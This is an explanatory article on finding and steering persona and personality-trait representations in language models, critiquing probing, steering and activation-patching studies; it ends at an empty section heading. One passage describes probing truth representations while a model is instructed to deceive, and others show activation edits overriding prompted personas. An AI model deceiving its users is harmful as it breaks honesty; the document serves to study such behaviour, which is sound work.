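# Finding and controlling persona and personality representations inside language models

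## What it means to find a persona inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word and picking one. Developers train these networks on the writing of very many people, so one network can write in the voice of a pirate, a conservative voter or a patient schoolteacher. Chat models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen go through further training that gives them a default character, the helpful Assistant. Researchers look for such characters, and their personality traits, in the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each word. They also try to change the character by changing those numbers without changing the prompt. "Finding" a persona can mean only predicting it from these numbers, or it can mean showing that they produce it. Numbers that predict a persona do not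 always produce it, so each claim needs its own experiment.

### Personas, traits and how researchers score them

A persona is a character that the model speaks as. A trait is a disposition that a persona can have more or less of, such as extraversion or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A pirate persona, for example, can be talkative or sullen. Because a trait varies by degree, an experiment might find it represented as a single line through the model's internal space, with more of the trait towards one end. A persona combines a mixture of traits with a vocabulary, a biography and a set of opinions, so one line may not capture all of it.

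Tone can also be mistaken for personality. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) varies personality, role and expressive style separately. In its English dialogues, expressive style shifted the traits that the replies appeared to show, even when the prompt specified no trait. A researcher who compares cheerful replies with curt ones to study extraversion may therefore be studying tone instead.

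Most of this work uses the Big Five, a standard set of traits in personality psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its reverse, emotional stability). Psychologists measure these traits with questionnaires of ten to several hundred statements. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, usually on a five-point scale. Each trait has several statements, some worded in reverse so that agreement lowers the score, and the average is the respondent's score for that trait.

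Researchers can put the same statements to a model, with or without a persona in the prompt. The answers are the model's description of itself, so an answer that it is well organised doesn't show that it behaves that way. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) tries to avoid relying on self-description by comparing trait directions inside a model with an outside reference, the structure of human personality impressions.

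The other common measure uses the model's ordinary replies. An LLM judge, which is a second language model, is given a description of the trait and scores how strongly a reply shows it. Many experiments also have the judge score coherence, since an intervention can change the trait score simply by making the text incoherent. The judge has only the text to go on, so its trait score may well reflect style rather than personality.

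### The parts of the network

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, the model that Yap (2026) steered in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, has 40 layers and represents each token with 2,048 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a typical layer has many heads working side by side. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) transforms the numbers at each token without looking at the others. Both parts add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

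x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

An activation, written h below, is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes stays there unless a later component cancels it. A trait that a researcher can read at layer 20 may have been written at layer 5. Researchers can also intervene easily by adding a vector of their own to the stream, just as a head or an MLP does.

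The tokens in the stream come from both the prompt and the model's own reply, so the source of a trait-related activation can be ambiguous. An activation may carry information about agreeableness because the user pasted in a story about a kind nurse, or because the model is about to write something kind. The features in *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) illustrate the first case. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In text that the model processed, an agreeableness feature became active on expressions of empathy and compassion, while a conscientiousness feature often peaked at the end of a clause, once its meaning was complete. The features also stayed active when the text was paraphrased, which is good evidence that they track the trait's meaning and not particular words. Token-by-token activation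 maps cannot show whether these features make the model itself act agreeably or conscientiously. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* starts with the model's own expression of a trait. The model generates two contrasting behaviours, and the vector comes from the difference between their activations.

### Reading a direction and adding it

The usual starting point is a contrast set: matched examples with and without the trait. From it a researcher can build two kinds of direction. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers,

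score = w · h + b,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b so that the score predicts a label or a questionnaire result, and then checks the prediction on examples that played no part in the fitting. The difference of means needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activation without the trait from the average with it:

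v = μ_present − μ_absent.

To see how far an activation lies along v, one computes its projection, (v · h) / ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. To steer, one replaces h with

h + αv

while the model writes. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the trait.

For example, if each activation has only two numbers, and the trait-present activations average (3, 1) and the trait-absent ones (1, 2), then the difference is v = (2, −1), whose length is √5, about 2.24. The trait-present average projects to 2.24 and the trait-absent average to 0, so the halfway point is 1.12. A new activation h = (2, 2) projects to (4 − 2)/2.24 = 0.89, slightly on the trait-absent side. Adding 0.5v to h gives (3, 1.5), which projects to 2.01, close to the trait-present average. Subtracting the part of h that lies along v, (v · h / ‖v‖²)v, removes the direction instead. Here that part is (0.8,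 −0.4), which leaves (1.2, 2.4), with a projection of 0.

All of this assumes that traits correspond to straight lines. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak form of this hypothesis, that some features are linear, from a strong form, that all are. They find much better support for the weak form, so experiments are needed to determine whether a given personality trait is linear.

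### From contrast sets to control

Probes are older than chat models, and researchers were already steering models with difference vectors by 2023. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combined reading and controlling representations into a single research programme and gave it its name. They aimed to study concepts such as honesty and power-seeking through patterns across the whole activation, without first working out what each neuron or attention head does.

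Their procedure has three steps. First, they prompt the model to bring out either a concept or what they call a function, such as honesty in the model's own answers. For a concept, the prompt asks how much of it a passage contains. For a function, a chat model responds under one instruction that calls for the behaviour and under another that does not. Second, they record the model's activations, at the last token for a concept and at the tokens of the response for a function. Third, they pair the activations, subtract, and take the direction along which the differences vary most, the first principal component. They call this direction the "reading vector", and between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough to find it.

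The same vector can then be used to control the model by adding it to the activations, subtracting it from them or projecting it out, as in the toy example. Zou and colleagues also tried computing a new difference for every input by running it under two opposed prompts. This worked considerably better than a fixed vector but required extra computation for each reply. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their methods raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model. However, they warned that a direction that works well for reading may not work well for control.

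*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on the approach and lists personality traits among the concepts it covers. Later pipelines automate the first step by generating the contrasting prompts from a description of the trait.

### What "localised" can mean

A paper that locates a persona or trait at some layer, head or direction may be making any of three claims. Decodability means that the information can be read there. Sufficiency means that changing the activation there changes the behaviour. Necessity means that removing something there eliminates the behaviour.

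| Experiment | What the researcher does | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Predicts the trait from activations on new examples | Decodability |
| Steering | Adds αv while the model writes, then scores the reply | Sufficiency |
| Patching in | Copies an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it | Sufficiency |
| Patching out | Copies an activation from a run without the behaviour into a run with it | Necessity |
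| Ablation | Sets an activation to zero or to its average, or projects out a direction | Necessity |

Steering supports sufficiency only in a loose sense, because the added vector may produce more of the behaviour by a route that the model never takes on its own. Zou and colleagues set a stricter test, borrowed from rescue experiments in genetics, in which researchers remove the concept completely, restore only the activity in question, and see whether the behaviour returns. The results of steering also depend on its strength. In Yap's experiments, a vector for autonomy made the model act more and ask the user less at strengths of α = 2 and α = 3, but above 5 the model stopped making tool calls altogether. A fair test therefore needs to check that the model remains coherent, and to compare the vector with a random one that disturbs the model about as much.

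Activation patching is more precise, because the replacement comes from a real run of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for each layer and component shows where the identity of the landmark matters. The method can't detect components that do the same thing for both prompts, so patching between a pirate prompt and a banker prompt would miss any components that all role-play uses in the same way.

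Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. Suppose a pirate voice appears only when two heads, A and B, both carry the right information. Restoring A alone does not bring the voice back, because B still carries the wrong information. Disrupting either head removes the voice. Now suppose either head is enough. Restoring A brings the voice back, but disrupting A changes nothing, because B still produces the voice. A researcher who ran only one kind of patching would miss both heads in one of these cases.

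Real models contain arrangements of the second sort. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which become active when other heads fail, and cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation would then show only about 30% of the original component's contribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls the evidence for a circuit strong only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

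### Why a good projection does not show use

The toy model also shows how a direction can distinguish trait-present from trait-absent activations without affecting the output. Suppose that the later layers respond only to the first number plus twice the second. The trait-present average (3, 1) and the trait-absent average (1, 2) then both give 5. The activation (2, 2) gives 6 before steering, and (3, 1.5) gives 6 after it. The projection on v separates the two averages, but adding any multiple of v leaves the later layers' response unchanged. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations "epiphenomenal", meaning that they are present in the activations but have no causal connection to the output. The contrast set can produce such a direction. If every trait-present prompt contains certain words, a probe may detect those words rather than the trait.

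Yap found what looks like a real case. He built contrasting prompts for five traits of AI agents, fitted a probe to each trait, and turned the probe weights into steering vectors. Two of the probes worked at the same layer and were almost equally accurate, with an R² (the share of variation a probe accounts for) of 0.795 for risk calibration and 0.792 for eagerness to use tools. Over 50 test scenarios, the tool-use vector produced an increase of 0.39 standard deviations in the number of tool calls the model made without asking the user. The risk vector did not increase that number, and mostly stopped the model from acting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to risk calibration, since a count of tool calls measures eagerness to use tools much better than it measures attitude to risk. Even so, a researcher could not have predicted from the probe scores which vector would work.

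In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single probe that read truth from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to deceive, labelled statements true or false. They split the activations into sparse features and compared features that mattered only to the probe with features to which the model's answer was also sensitive. Removing 16 of the shared features changed 13% of the answers, while removing 16 probe-only features changed 6% and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The probe's own reading moved most when the probe-only features were removed. Removing 54 shared features changed 27% of the answers. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answer, but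 their weight in the probe was a poor guide to the size of that effect.

The best probe and the best steering vector can also differ for a statistical reason. A probe works better if it gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary widely, because that variation blurs the boundary between classes. Suppose the first number in the toy model has four times the variance of the second, and the two vary independently. The standard correction divides each entry of v by the variance of the corresponding number, which turns (2, −1) into (0.5, −1). The new direction separates the classes better, but it no longer points from one class's average to the other's.

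Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three chat models, and compared how strongly they steered when each disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the plain difference of means. But when steering towards truthful answers, the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. Neither concept is a personality trait, so the gaps may differ in size for personality traits, but the statistical argument applies to any contrast set.

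Conversely, a failed probe does not rule out control. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a case in which steering changed the behaviour although the information was not decodable.

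## Which layers separate persona statements

Decodability is the easiest of the three claims to test. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) tested it for fourteen personas and traits in three 32-layer chat models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Granite 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct). They ran statements through each model and looked for the layers where statements that fit a persona differ most from statements that don't. They concluded that large differences appear only in the final third of the layers, but their results support this much better for Llama than for the other two models. The results also concern text that the models read, not characters that the models played.

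### The statements

The statements come from a public collection that Perez and colleagues released in 2023 with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. A language model wrote them, labelled each one as matching or not matching the persona, and gave a confidence for the label. Cintas and colleagues kept only statements with a label confidence of at least 0.85, and used 300 matching and 300 non-matching statements per set.

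Five of the fourteen sets cover the Big Five. Another five cover ethical positions: virtue ethics, cultural relativism, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism and moral nihilism (the view that nothing is morally wrong). The last four cover political positions: conservative, liberal, anti-immigration and anti-LGBTQ-rights. The paper calls all fourteen "personas", although the Big Five sets describe traits.

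A non-matching statement may not express the opposite persona's view. One non-matching statement in the liberal set says that women should be subservient to men, and nothing like it appears in the conservative set. The liberal set therefore contrasts liberal statements with a mixture of views a liberal would reject, so a direction built from it may not run from liberal to conservative.

For every statement, the researchers saved the last token's activation at each layer, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. Only the last token's activation can draw on the whole statement, because that token comes after all the others.

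### Separation from layer to layer

Comparing 4,096 numbers directly is awkward, so the researchers first reduced them with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The components they kept accounted for 66–90% of the variation, depending on the set. Because the analysis ignores the labels, a trait that shifts the activations only slightly could disappear at this step, even if a linear probe could detect it.

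They then treated the matching and non-matching statements as two clusters and measured how far apart these lie. One measure is the plain distance between the two cluster centres. Another is the silhouette score. For each statement, let a be its average distance to the other statements in its own cluster, and b its average distance to those in the other cluster. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

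and the silhouette is the average of s over all statements. It is near 0 when the clusters overlap and near 1 when they are compact and far apart. A statement with a score of 0.5 is twice as far from the other cluster as from its own.

| Set | Measure | Llama, layer 1 → 31 | Mistral, layer 1 → 31 | Granite, layer 1 → 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Silhouette | 0.500 → 0.792 | 0.370 → 0.251 | 0.420 → 0.611 |
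| | Distance | 0.40 → 27.6 | 0.11 → 5.4 | 0.29 → 17.6 |
| Openness | Silhouette | 0.602 → 0.795 | 0.423 → 0.235 | 0.491 → 0.991 |
| | Distance | 0.41 → 27.6 | 0.11 → 5.1 | 0.27 → 2,073.7 |
| Conservative | Silhouette | 0.685 → 0.818 | 0.360 → 0.230 | 0.511 → 0.993 |
| | Distance | 0.40 → 27.2 | 0.08 → 4.9 | 0.28 → 21,282.9 |

In Llama, both measures rise for all fourteen sets. The distance between centres is largest from about layer 20 onwards in all three models, which is the main evidence for the claim about the final third.

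Distance is a poor measure for comparing layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so activations can grow longer with depth. If every activation became 50 times as long and nothing else changed, the distance between the centres would also grow 50-fold, but the silhouette would stay the same because a and b grow together. Mistral's results look similar. From layer 1 to layer 31, its distance for agreeableness grows about 49-fold, while its silhouette falls in all fourteen sets. Its clusters therefore move apart only in absolute terms between these layers, though its middle layers may separate the statements better than either. Llama's silhouettes rise, so growing activations cannot be the whole explanation there.

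Granite's distances at layer 31 have a different problem. They lie between 16 and 19 in nine sets, but range from about 2,000 to 28,000 in the other five (openness, virtue ethics, utilitarianism, conservative and liberal), where silhouettes are above 0.99. It is hard to see why statements about openness should lie over 120 times further apart than statements about conscientiousness. A few units with very large values on certain tokens could produce these figures, which would then reflect those tokens more than the persona.

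The reported spread is also too small to be a useful margin of error. According to the paper, each of five runs drew 100 matching and 100 non-matching statements at random, but Llama's silhouette scores at layer 31 were identical to four decimal places. Fresh samples would vary more than that, so the runs probably reused the same statements.

### Searching for the units that differ

The researchers next looked for the numbers in the last layer's activation, here called units, that distinguish a persona. They did this only for Llama, using a method called Deep Scan, which several of them had already helped apply to anomaly detection in images, text and audio. Deep Scan works in three steps.

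First, Deep Scan records each unit's values on the non-matching statements, which form the expected distribution for that unit. Second, it takes a mixed batch of test statements and computes an empirical p-value for every unit on every statement. The p-value is the fraction of expected values that exceed the observed one, so if 3 of 300 are higher, it is 0.01. Third, it searches for a group of statements and a group of units whose p-values together depart most from chance. By chance, about 5% of p-values would fall below 0.05. A block of 40 statements and 100 units has 4,000 p-values, so chance would put about 200 below 0.05, and 1,000 would be far more than expected.

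There are too many possible blocks to try them all, so Deep Scan alternates between two steps. It holds the units fixed and picks the statements that raise the score most, then holds those statements fixed and picks the units the same way. It repeats these steps, and the units it ends with are the "salient" ones for that persona.

The search does not use the labels of the test statements, so the labels can serve as a check. Precision is the share of the selected statements that really match the persona, and recall is the share of matching statements that the search selected. At the last layer, precision ran from 0.77 for deontology to above 0.99 for agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness, and recall from 0.76 for neuroticism to 0.998 for agreeableness. The conservative set had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.82. (The paper's table prints that row under the abbreviation for conscientiousness,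 which has its own row further down.)

This is good evidence that the last layer distinguishes matching from non-matching statements. The results for k-means, a standard method that divides points into clusters without labels, support this more strongly than the paper claims. On agreeableness, k-means had a mean precision of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.37. These figures would result if it sorted every statement correctly in five runs out of six and swapped the names of the two clusters in the sixth. The swap would not be a real error, because k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily. The two kinds of agreeableness statement may therefore be so far apart that almost any method can separate them, and Deep Scan's apparent advantage on this trait may not be real.

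At layer 1, by contrast, Deep Scan did badly, with a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.25 on agreeableness. These results seem to conflict with the silhouette score of 0.50 at the same layer, which suggests clearly separated clusters. Some of the disagreement may arise because Deep Scan examines units one at a time, while principal components combine them. Until someone resolves it, neither result establishes how much the earliest layers separate the statements.

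### Telling one persona from its neighbours

A harder test is to distinguish one persona's matching statements from those of other personas on the same topic, such as conservative statements from liberal, anti-immigration and anti-LGBTQ-rights ones. Deep Scan did this well for only four of the fourteen sets (anti-immigration, anti-LGBTQ-rights, neuroticism and moral nihilism), with precision between 0.74 and 0.97. For nine others, including the conservative (0.47) and liberal (0.57) sets, precision was between 0.42 and 0.63. Selecting every statement would have given a precision of 0.5 if half the test statements belonged to the target persona. Utilitarianism had high precision (0.93), but the search found only half of its statements.

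Subject matter and tone could explain much of the four successes. Opponents of immigration and of LGBTQ rights each write about a single subject, moral nihilists deny what the other ethical positions assert, and neurotic statements are gloomy, while the matching statements for other traits are mostly cheerful. Whole topics were even easier to separate, with precision of 0.89 for political statements against the rest, 0.98 for personality and above 0.99 for ethics, as one would expect if the units responded to what a statement is about.

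The researchers also counted how many salient units the personas on a topic share. These counts come from the first kind of search, which compares each persona's matching statements with its own non-matching ones.

| Topic | Units shared by all its personas | Units unique to one persona |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics (5 sets) | 719 (17.55%) | 15–57 (0.37–1.39%) |
| Politics (4 sets) | 386 (9.42%) | 84–227 (2.05–5.54%) |
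| Personality (5 sets) | 312 (7.62%) | 62–209 (1.51–5.10%) |

Cintas and colleagues conclude that political views have more distinct locations, while ethical views rely on units that serve several concepts at once. The comparison needs a baseline for chance because the salient sets are large. One table lists 1,721 to 2,692 salient units, out of 4,096, for the five personality sets. Five random sets of those sizes would share about 185 units, more than half of the 312 observed. Another table lists much smaller sets for three of the same traits (for example, 1,167 units for agreeableness instead of 2,210), even though the precision and recall are the same. With the smaller counts, chance would account for only about 20 shared units. Some of the ethical sets' larger overlap could likewise come from larger salient sets rather than shared meaning.

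Shared units may also respond to something simpler than personality or ethics, such as pleasant language. One matching statement for agreeableness is "Everyone should be treated with kindness, dignity and respect", and one non-matching statement is "I rudely insist on having things done my own way". A unit that responded to pleasant language would separate these two, and would also separate a statement about working hard from one about missing deadlines.

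### What reading a statement leaves open

The separation Cintas and colleagues found could come from the wording of the statements or from their meaning. They did not run a paraphrase test like the one in *From Representations to Behaviors*, which would help tell the two apart.

Even a separation based purely on meaning would only show how the model represents text it processes, and a model can process a conservative statement without adopting a conservative persona. Adopting a persona changes the model's representations. In *Persona Perspectives* (2026), probes trained without any persona gave politically slanted ratings of truth and morality once the model had adopted a liberal or conservative persona.

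The last token's final-layer activation determines the model's next-token prediction, so kind and rude sentences may separate in late layers partly because the model predicts different continuations for them.

Cintas and colleagues did not change any activations and leave such interventions to future work. The layers where statements are furthest apart may not be the layers that produce persona-driven behaviour. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain trace the effect of a persona prompt to early MLP layers and middle attention layers, well before the final third.

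### Moving activations across a probe's boundary

An experiment in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (Ju, Shao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to persona adoption and includes an intervention. The researchers told models to answer with one of three personalities (neuroticism, extraversion or agreeableness), then asked for their opinion of a subject, such as the Venetian island of Murano. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the prompted personality from the activation of the last prompt token.

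The paper scored the classifiers by V-information, which measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. With three equally common labels, a perfect classifier scores ln 3, or about 1.099. (The paper defines the measure with base-2 logarithms, which would make the maximum 1.585, but its scores level off at 1.099.) In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average was 0.417 over layers 0–3, 0.881 over layers 4–7, 1.044 over layers 8–11 and 1.098 over layers 12–15, and it stayed at the maximum in later layers. Most of the other open models tested followed a similar curve. Chat versions generally scored 1–3% higher than their base versions in the middle and upper layers.

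A trait can thus be almost perfectly readable by the middle of the network, although Cintas and colleagues found the largest separation near its end. The two results are compatible because a trained classifier can use any direction that separates a trait, however little of the variation that direction explains, whereas principal components capture the directions that vary most. The tasks also differ, since Ju and colleagues' prompts name the personality outright and the classifier may simply detect that word. The end of the prompt is the same whichever personality it names, so attention has to carry the information there from earlier tokens. The rise over the first dozen layers may show where information about the word reaches the end of the prompt, rather than where the model computes how an extravert would answer.

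To edit a reply, the researchers used the same classifiers while the model was writing. At each new token and each layer, they left the activation h alone if the classifier already favoured the target personality. Otherwise they replaced it with

h + [(t − b − w · h) / ‖w‖²] w, where t = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here w and b are the classifier's weights and constant for the target, and p is the probability the classifier should assign to it. The edit is the smallest change to h that brings the classifier's score to t, the score corresponding to p. For example, if w = (2, −1), b = 0 and h = (1, 2), the score is 0. For p = 0.9 the required score is 2.20, so the edit adds 0.44w and gives about (1.88, 1.56). Ordinary steering adds the same αv every time, while this method adds only enough to bring each token's score to t.

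The test was demanding because the prompt specified one personality while the edit pushed towards another. A separately trained text classifier classified whether the reply showed the target personality, and GPT-4 rated the reply from 1 to 5 against adjectives for that personality, before and after editing. The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were as follows.

| Prompted personality → target | Success | Change in GPT-4's rating |
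|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism → extraversion | 88.1% | +3.64 |
| Neuroticism → agreeableness | 3.3% | +1.35 |
| Agreeableness → neuroticism | 78.1% | +3.15 |
| Agreeableness → extraversion | 100.0% | +0.76 |
| Extraversion → neuroticism | 95.9% | +3.15 |
| Extraversion → agreeableness | 35.0% | +0.37 |

The method's average success rate was 66.7%, compared with 10.9% for IKE, which puts worked examples in the prompt, and 13.7% for MEND, which changes the model's weights. On Llama 2 7B Chat and the base Llama 3.1, the method averaged about 44%, compared with roughly 30% for the alternatives. Changing activations can therefore override an explicit instruction, at least for some pairs of traits.

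Ju and colleagues attribute the uneven results to the distance between traits in the middle layers. Neuroticism and agreeableness are far apart there, with extraversion between them, so the researchers expect conversion between neuroticism and agreeableness to be hardest in both directions. But the distance is the same in both directions, while success was 3.3% one way and 78.1% the other. Agreeableness was a difficult target from either starting point. The scoring may partly explain these results. On the base model, the text classifier counted about 90% of neurotic replies as converted to extraversion with each of IKE and MEND, but GPT-4's ratings did not rise at all. This suggests that the classifier labels too many replies extraverted. GPT-4's description of an agreeable person is also flawed, because it lists both "honest" and "dishonest".

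The edits also do not show which layers matter. Ju and colleagues adjusted every layer where the classifier disagreed, including early ones where it was still unreliable, and did not compare their edits with random shifts of the same size. They also steered along probe weights, which Sadeghi and Becker found can be a poor choice for control. A difference-of-means direction might have worked better.

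The drawbacks were moderate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score fell from 64.75% to between 63.15% and 63.54%, depending on the target, compared with about 59–61% for the alternatives. Because MMLU answers are so short, the test would miss much of any damage that token-by-token edits do to long replies. Training the classifiers took 0.1 hours, compared with 48.5 hours for MEND, but generating each reply took 0.56 minutes, compared with 0.19 for the unedited model.

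## Tracing a persona prompt's effect by activation patching

Poonia and Jain (2025) looked for the layers through which a persona changes a model's answer by patching activations between runs whose persona prompts differed in as little as one word, such as "good student" and "bad student". Their results help trace the word's effect through the network, but changing the word barely affected how well the model answered.

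### The effect of one word

The main model was Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model with 16 layers. Each prompt began with a persona, gave an MMLU question with four options, and ended with "The best answer is", so the next token was the model's choice of letter. The sixteen personas differed in the word before "student":

- racial or national: Asian, Indian, African, British
- colour: White, Black, Brown, Yellow
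- positive: good, intelligent, bright, sharp
- negative: bad, dull, stupid, dumb

The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Every identity word is a single token, so the prompts align position by position. Poonia and Jain report 14,024 questions, but their counts for each pair of personas add up to 14,042.

On average, the negative personas gave the correct answer 0.27 percentage points less probability than the positive ones. With this many questions the difference is statistically clear (t = 11.7), but it hardly affects the number of correct answers. The good student answered 7,106 questions correctly and the bad student 7,079. On 517 questions only one of the two was right, the good student on 272 and the bad student on 245. If each of these questions had been equally likely to favour either persona, a gap at least this large would arise about a quarter of the time. The racial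 and colour words produced no consistent pattern, and Poonia and Jain drew no conclusion about stereotypes from them. Robbani (2026) also found a small effect in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, where replacing the whole demographic identity in a prompt moved Mistral-7B's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their error.

### Following one question through

Suppose the correct answer to a question is B, and the model answers B when prompted to be a good student but A when prompted to be a bad one. The good-student run is the "clean" run, and the bad-student run is the "corrupted" run. Poonia and Jain patched one component at a time, replacing its output in the corrupted run with its output from the clean run. The invented numbers below are logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

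| Run | A | B (correct) | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ("good student") | 17.8 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 17.1 |
| Corrupted ("bad student") | 18.0 | 17.8 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 17.0 |
| Corrupted, one MLP layer patched | 17.9 | 18.1 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 17.1 |

One of their two metrics is whether the patch gives the correct answer the highest logit, as it does here. The other is the relative logit difference,

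Δ_r = [l_correct(P) − l_correct(C)] − [μ(P) − μ(C)],

where P is the patched run, C the corrupted run, l_correct the logit of the correct answer and μ the mean logit of the four options. In the example, B rises by 0.3 and the mean by 0.1, so Δ_r = 0.2. Subtracting the mean gives credit to a component that helps B by lowering the other options. It also means that Δ_r can rise without any change of answer. If a patch lowered only D, by 2, Δ_r would be 0.5 and the model would still choose A.

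Restoring the whole clean run would give Δ_r = 0.4, so this patch recovers half of the difference. Poonia and Jain report Δ_r without dividing by that total, which makes pairs of personas hard to compare. Their lowest scores were for "good" and "sharp", whose outputs are so similar that there is little difference to recover.

A component can affect the answer directly, when its output stays in the residual stream and contributes to the final logits, or indirectly, when later layers read that output and change their own. To measure the direct effect, the researchers let the corrupted run proceed to the end, subtracted the component's corrupted output from the residual stream just before the final rescaling, and added its clean output. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. If this swap gave Δ_r = 0.02 in the example, the other 0.18 would have come through later layers.

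### Early MLP layers and middle attention layers

Across ten pairs of personas, patching MLP layers 1–3 and attention layers 9–11 had consistently larger effects than patching other layers. Only MLP layers near the end of the network had a direct effect, so the early ones must affect the output through later layers. Poonia and Jain then patched only the position of the identity word. In the first MLP layer, this had nearly the same effect as patching every position, but the effect quickly disappeared in later layers. They propose that early MLP layers build a representation of the persona at the identity word, and that middle attention layers then read it from that position.

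The first-layer result is less surprising given that the identity word is almost the only thing that differs between the runs that early in the network, so restoring the first MLP's output at that word is close to changing the word back. The effect is also "nearly complete" only relative to patching the same layer at all positions, and may be well short of the full difference between the runs. MLP layers 2 and 3 had large effects when patched at all positions together but much smaller effects when patched only at the identity word. Their contribution must therefore come mostly from other tokens, to which attention had already carried information about the word, and the proposed account leaves this out.

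Poonia and Jain patched single attention heads only in the 1B model. Patching strongly raised Δ_r for eight heads and strongly lowered it for four. For each of these twelve, they measured attention to the identity word, weighted by the size of the information the head takes from it. Five of the twelve, in layers 9, 10, 11 and 13, attended more to racial words than to the other identities. One of those five lowered Δ_r, so heads that attended strongly to race did not always push the model towards the clean answer.

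A further test links the two stages. When the researchers copied early MLP activations from a "good student" run into an "Asian student" run, the racial heads attended much less to the identity word. This shows that the early activations affect what the heads attend to, but it doesn't show that the change in attention alters the answer. A stricter test would restore the early MLP activations while holding those heads at their corrupted values, and check whether the correct answer still returned.

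The layer results were similar in Llama 3.2 3B. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the 18th MLP layer and the first attention layer also had large effects, but Poonia and Jain don't explain why.

### What the chosen questions can show

Poonia and Jain patched only questions that the first persona of a pair answered correctly and the second answered incorrectly, which left 71 to 300 questions per pair (0.5–2.1% of the total). Some such selection is necessary because patching needs a difference to restore. But changing one word reversed these answers, so the model was probably close to undecided on most of them. The layers that affect these close decisions may not be the ones that matter when a persona changes an answer the model would otherwise give confidently.

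The selection of questions also undermines Poonia and Jain's claim about bias. Copying activations from the helpful assistant into the Asian or White student improved the answers, which they take as a sign that these components introduce a bias that hampers reasoning. But they had kept only questions that the assistant got right and the student got wrong, so copying from the assistant could be expected to help even without any bias. For the Asian student, there were 262 such questions, and another 227 that the student got right and the assistant got wrong, where the same patch would be expected to make the answers worse. The effects were also larger for pairs that included the assistant, but these prompts differ in at least two words ("helpful assistant" against "White student").

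The researchers also did not compare the persona instruction with the same word used in another role. A prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant. The user is a bad student" would contain the same adjective without giving the model that persona. If the same early layers and heads had the same effect there, they would be responding to the word whatever its role. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that, in small models, information about the identity word can affect close decisions through early MLP layers and middle attention layers. It does not show that these layers hold a persona. It also does not show that the effect depends on them, because the researchers only restored clean activations and never removed them from a clean run.

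"Good student" is also a minimal persona. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured how much different instructions change a model's activations. In 14 chat models of up to 14 billion parameters, persona instructions noticeably changed 50% of layers on average. "Shakespearean actor" changed 61% and "kindergarten teacher" 36%, so a more distinctive voice may involve more of the network than a single adjective does. Usama and Chang also copied activations from a run without the instruction into the five most changed layers, and separately into the five least changed. Replacing activations in the most changed layers had the larger effect on the amount of code in the replies in 16 of 17 models. However, the test used only ten coding questions per model, and a larger change to the activations could be expected to have a larger effect in any layer.

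### Replacing the keys and values

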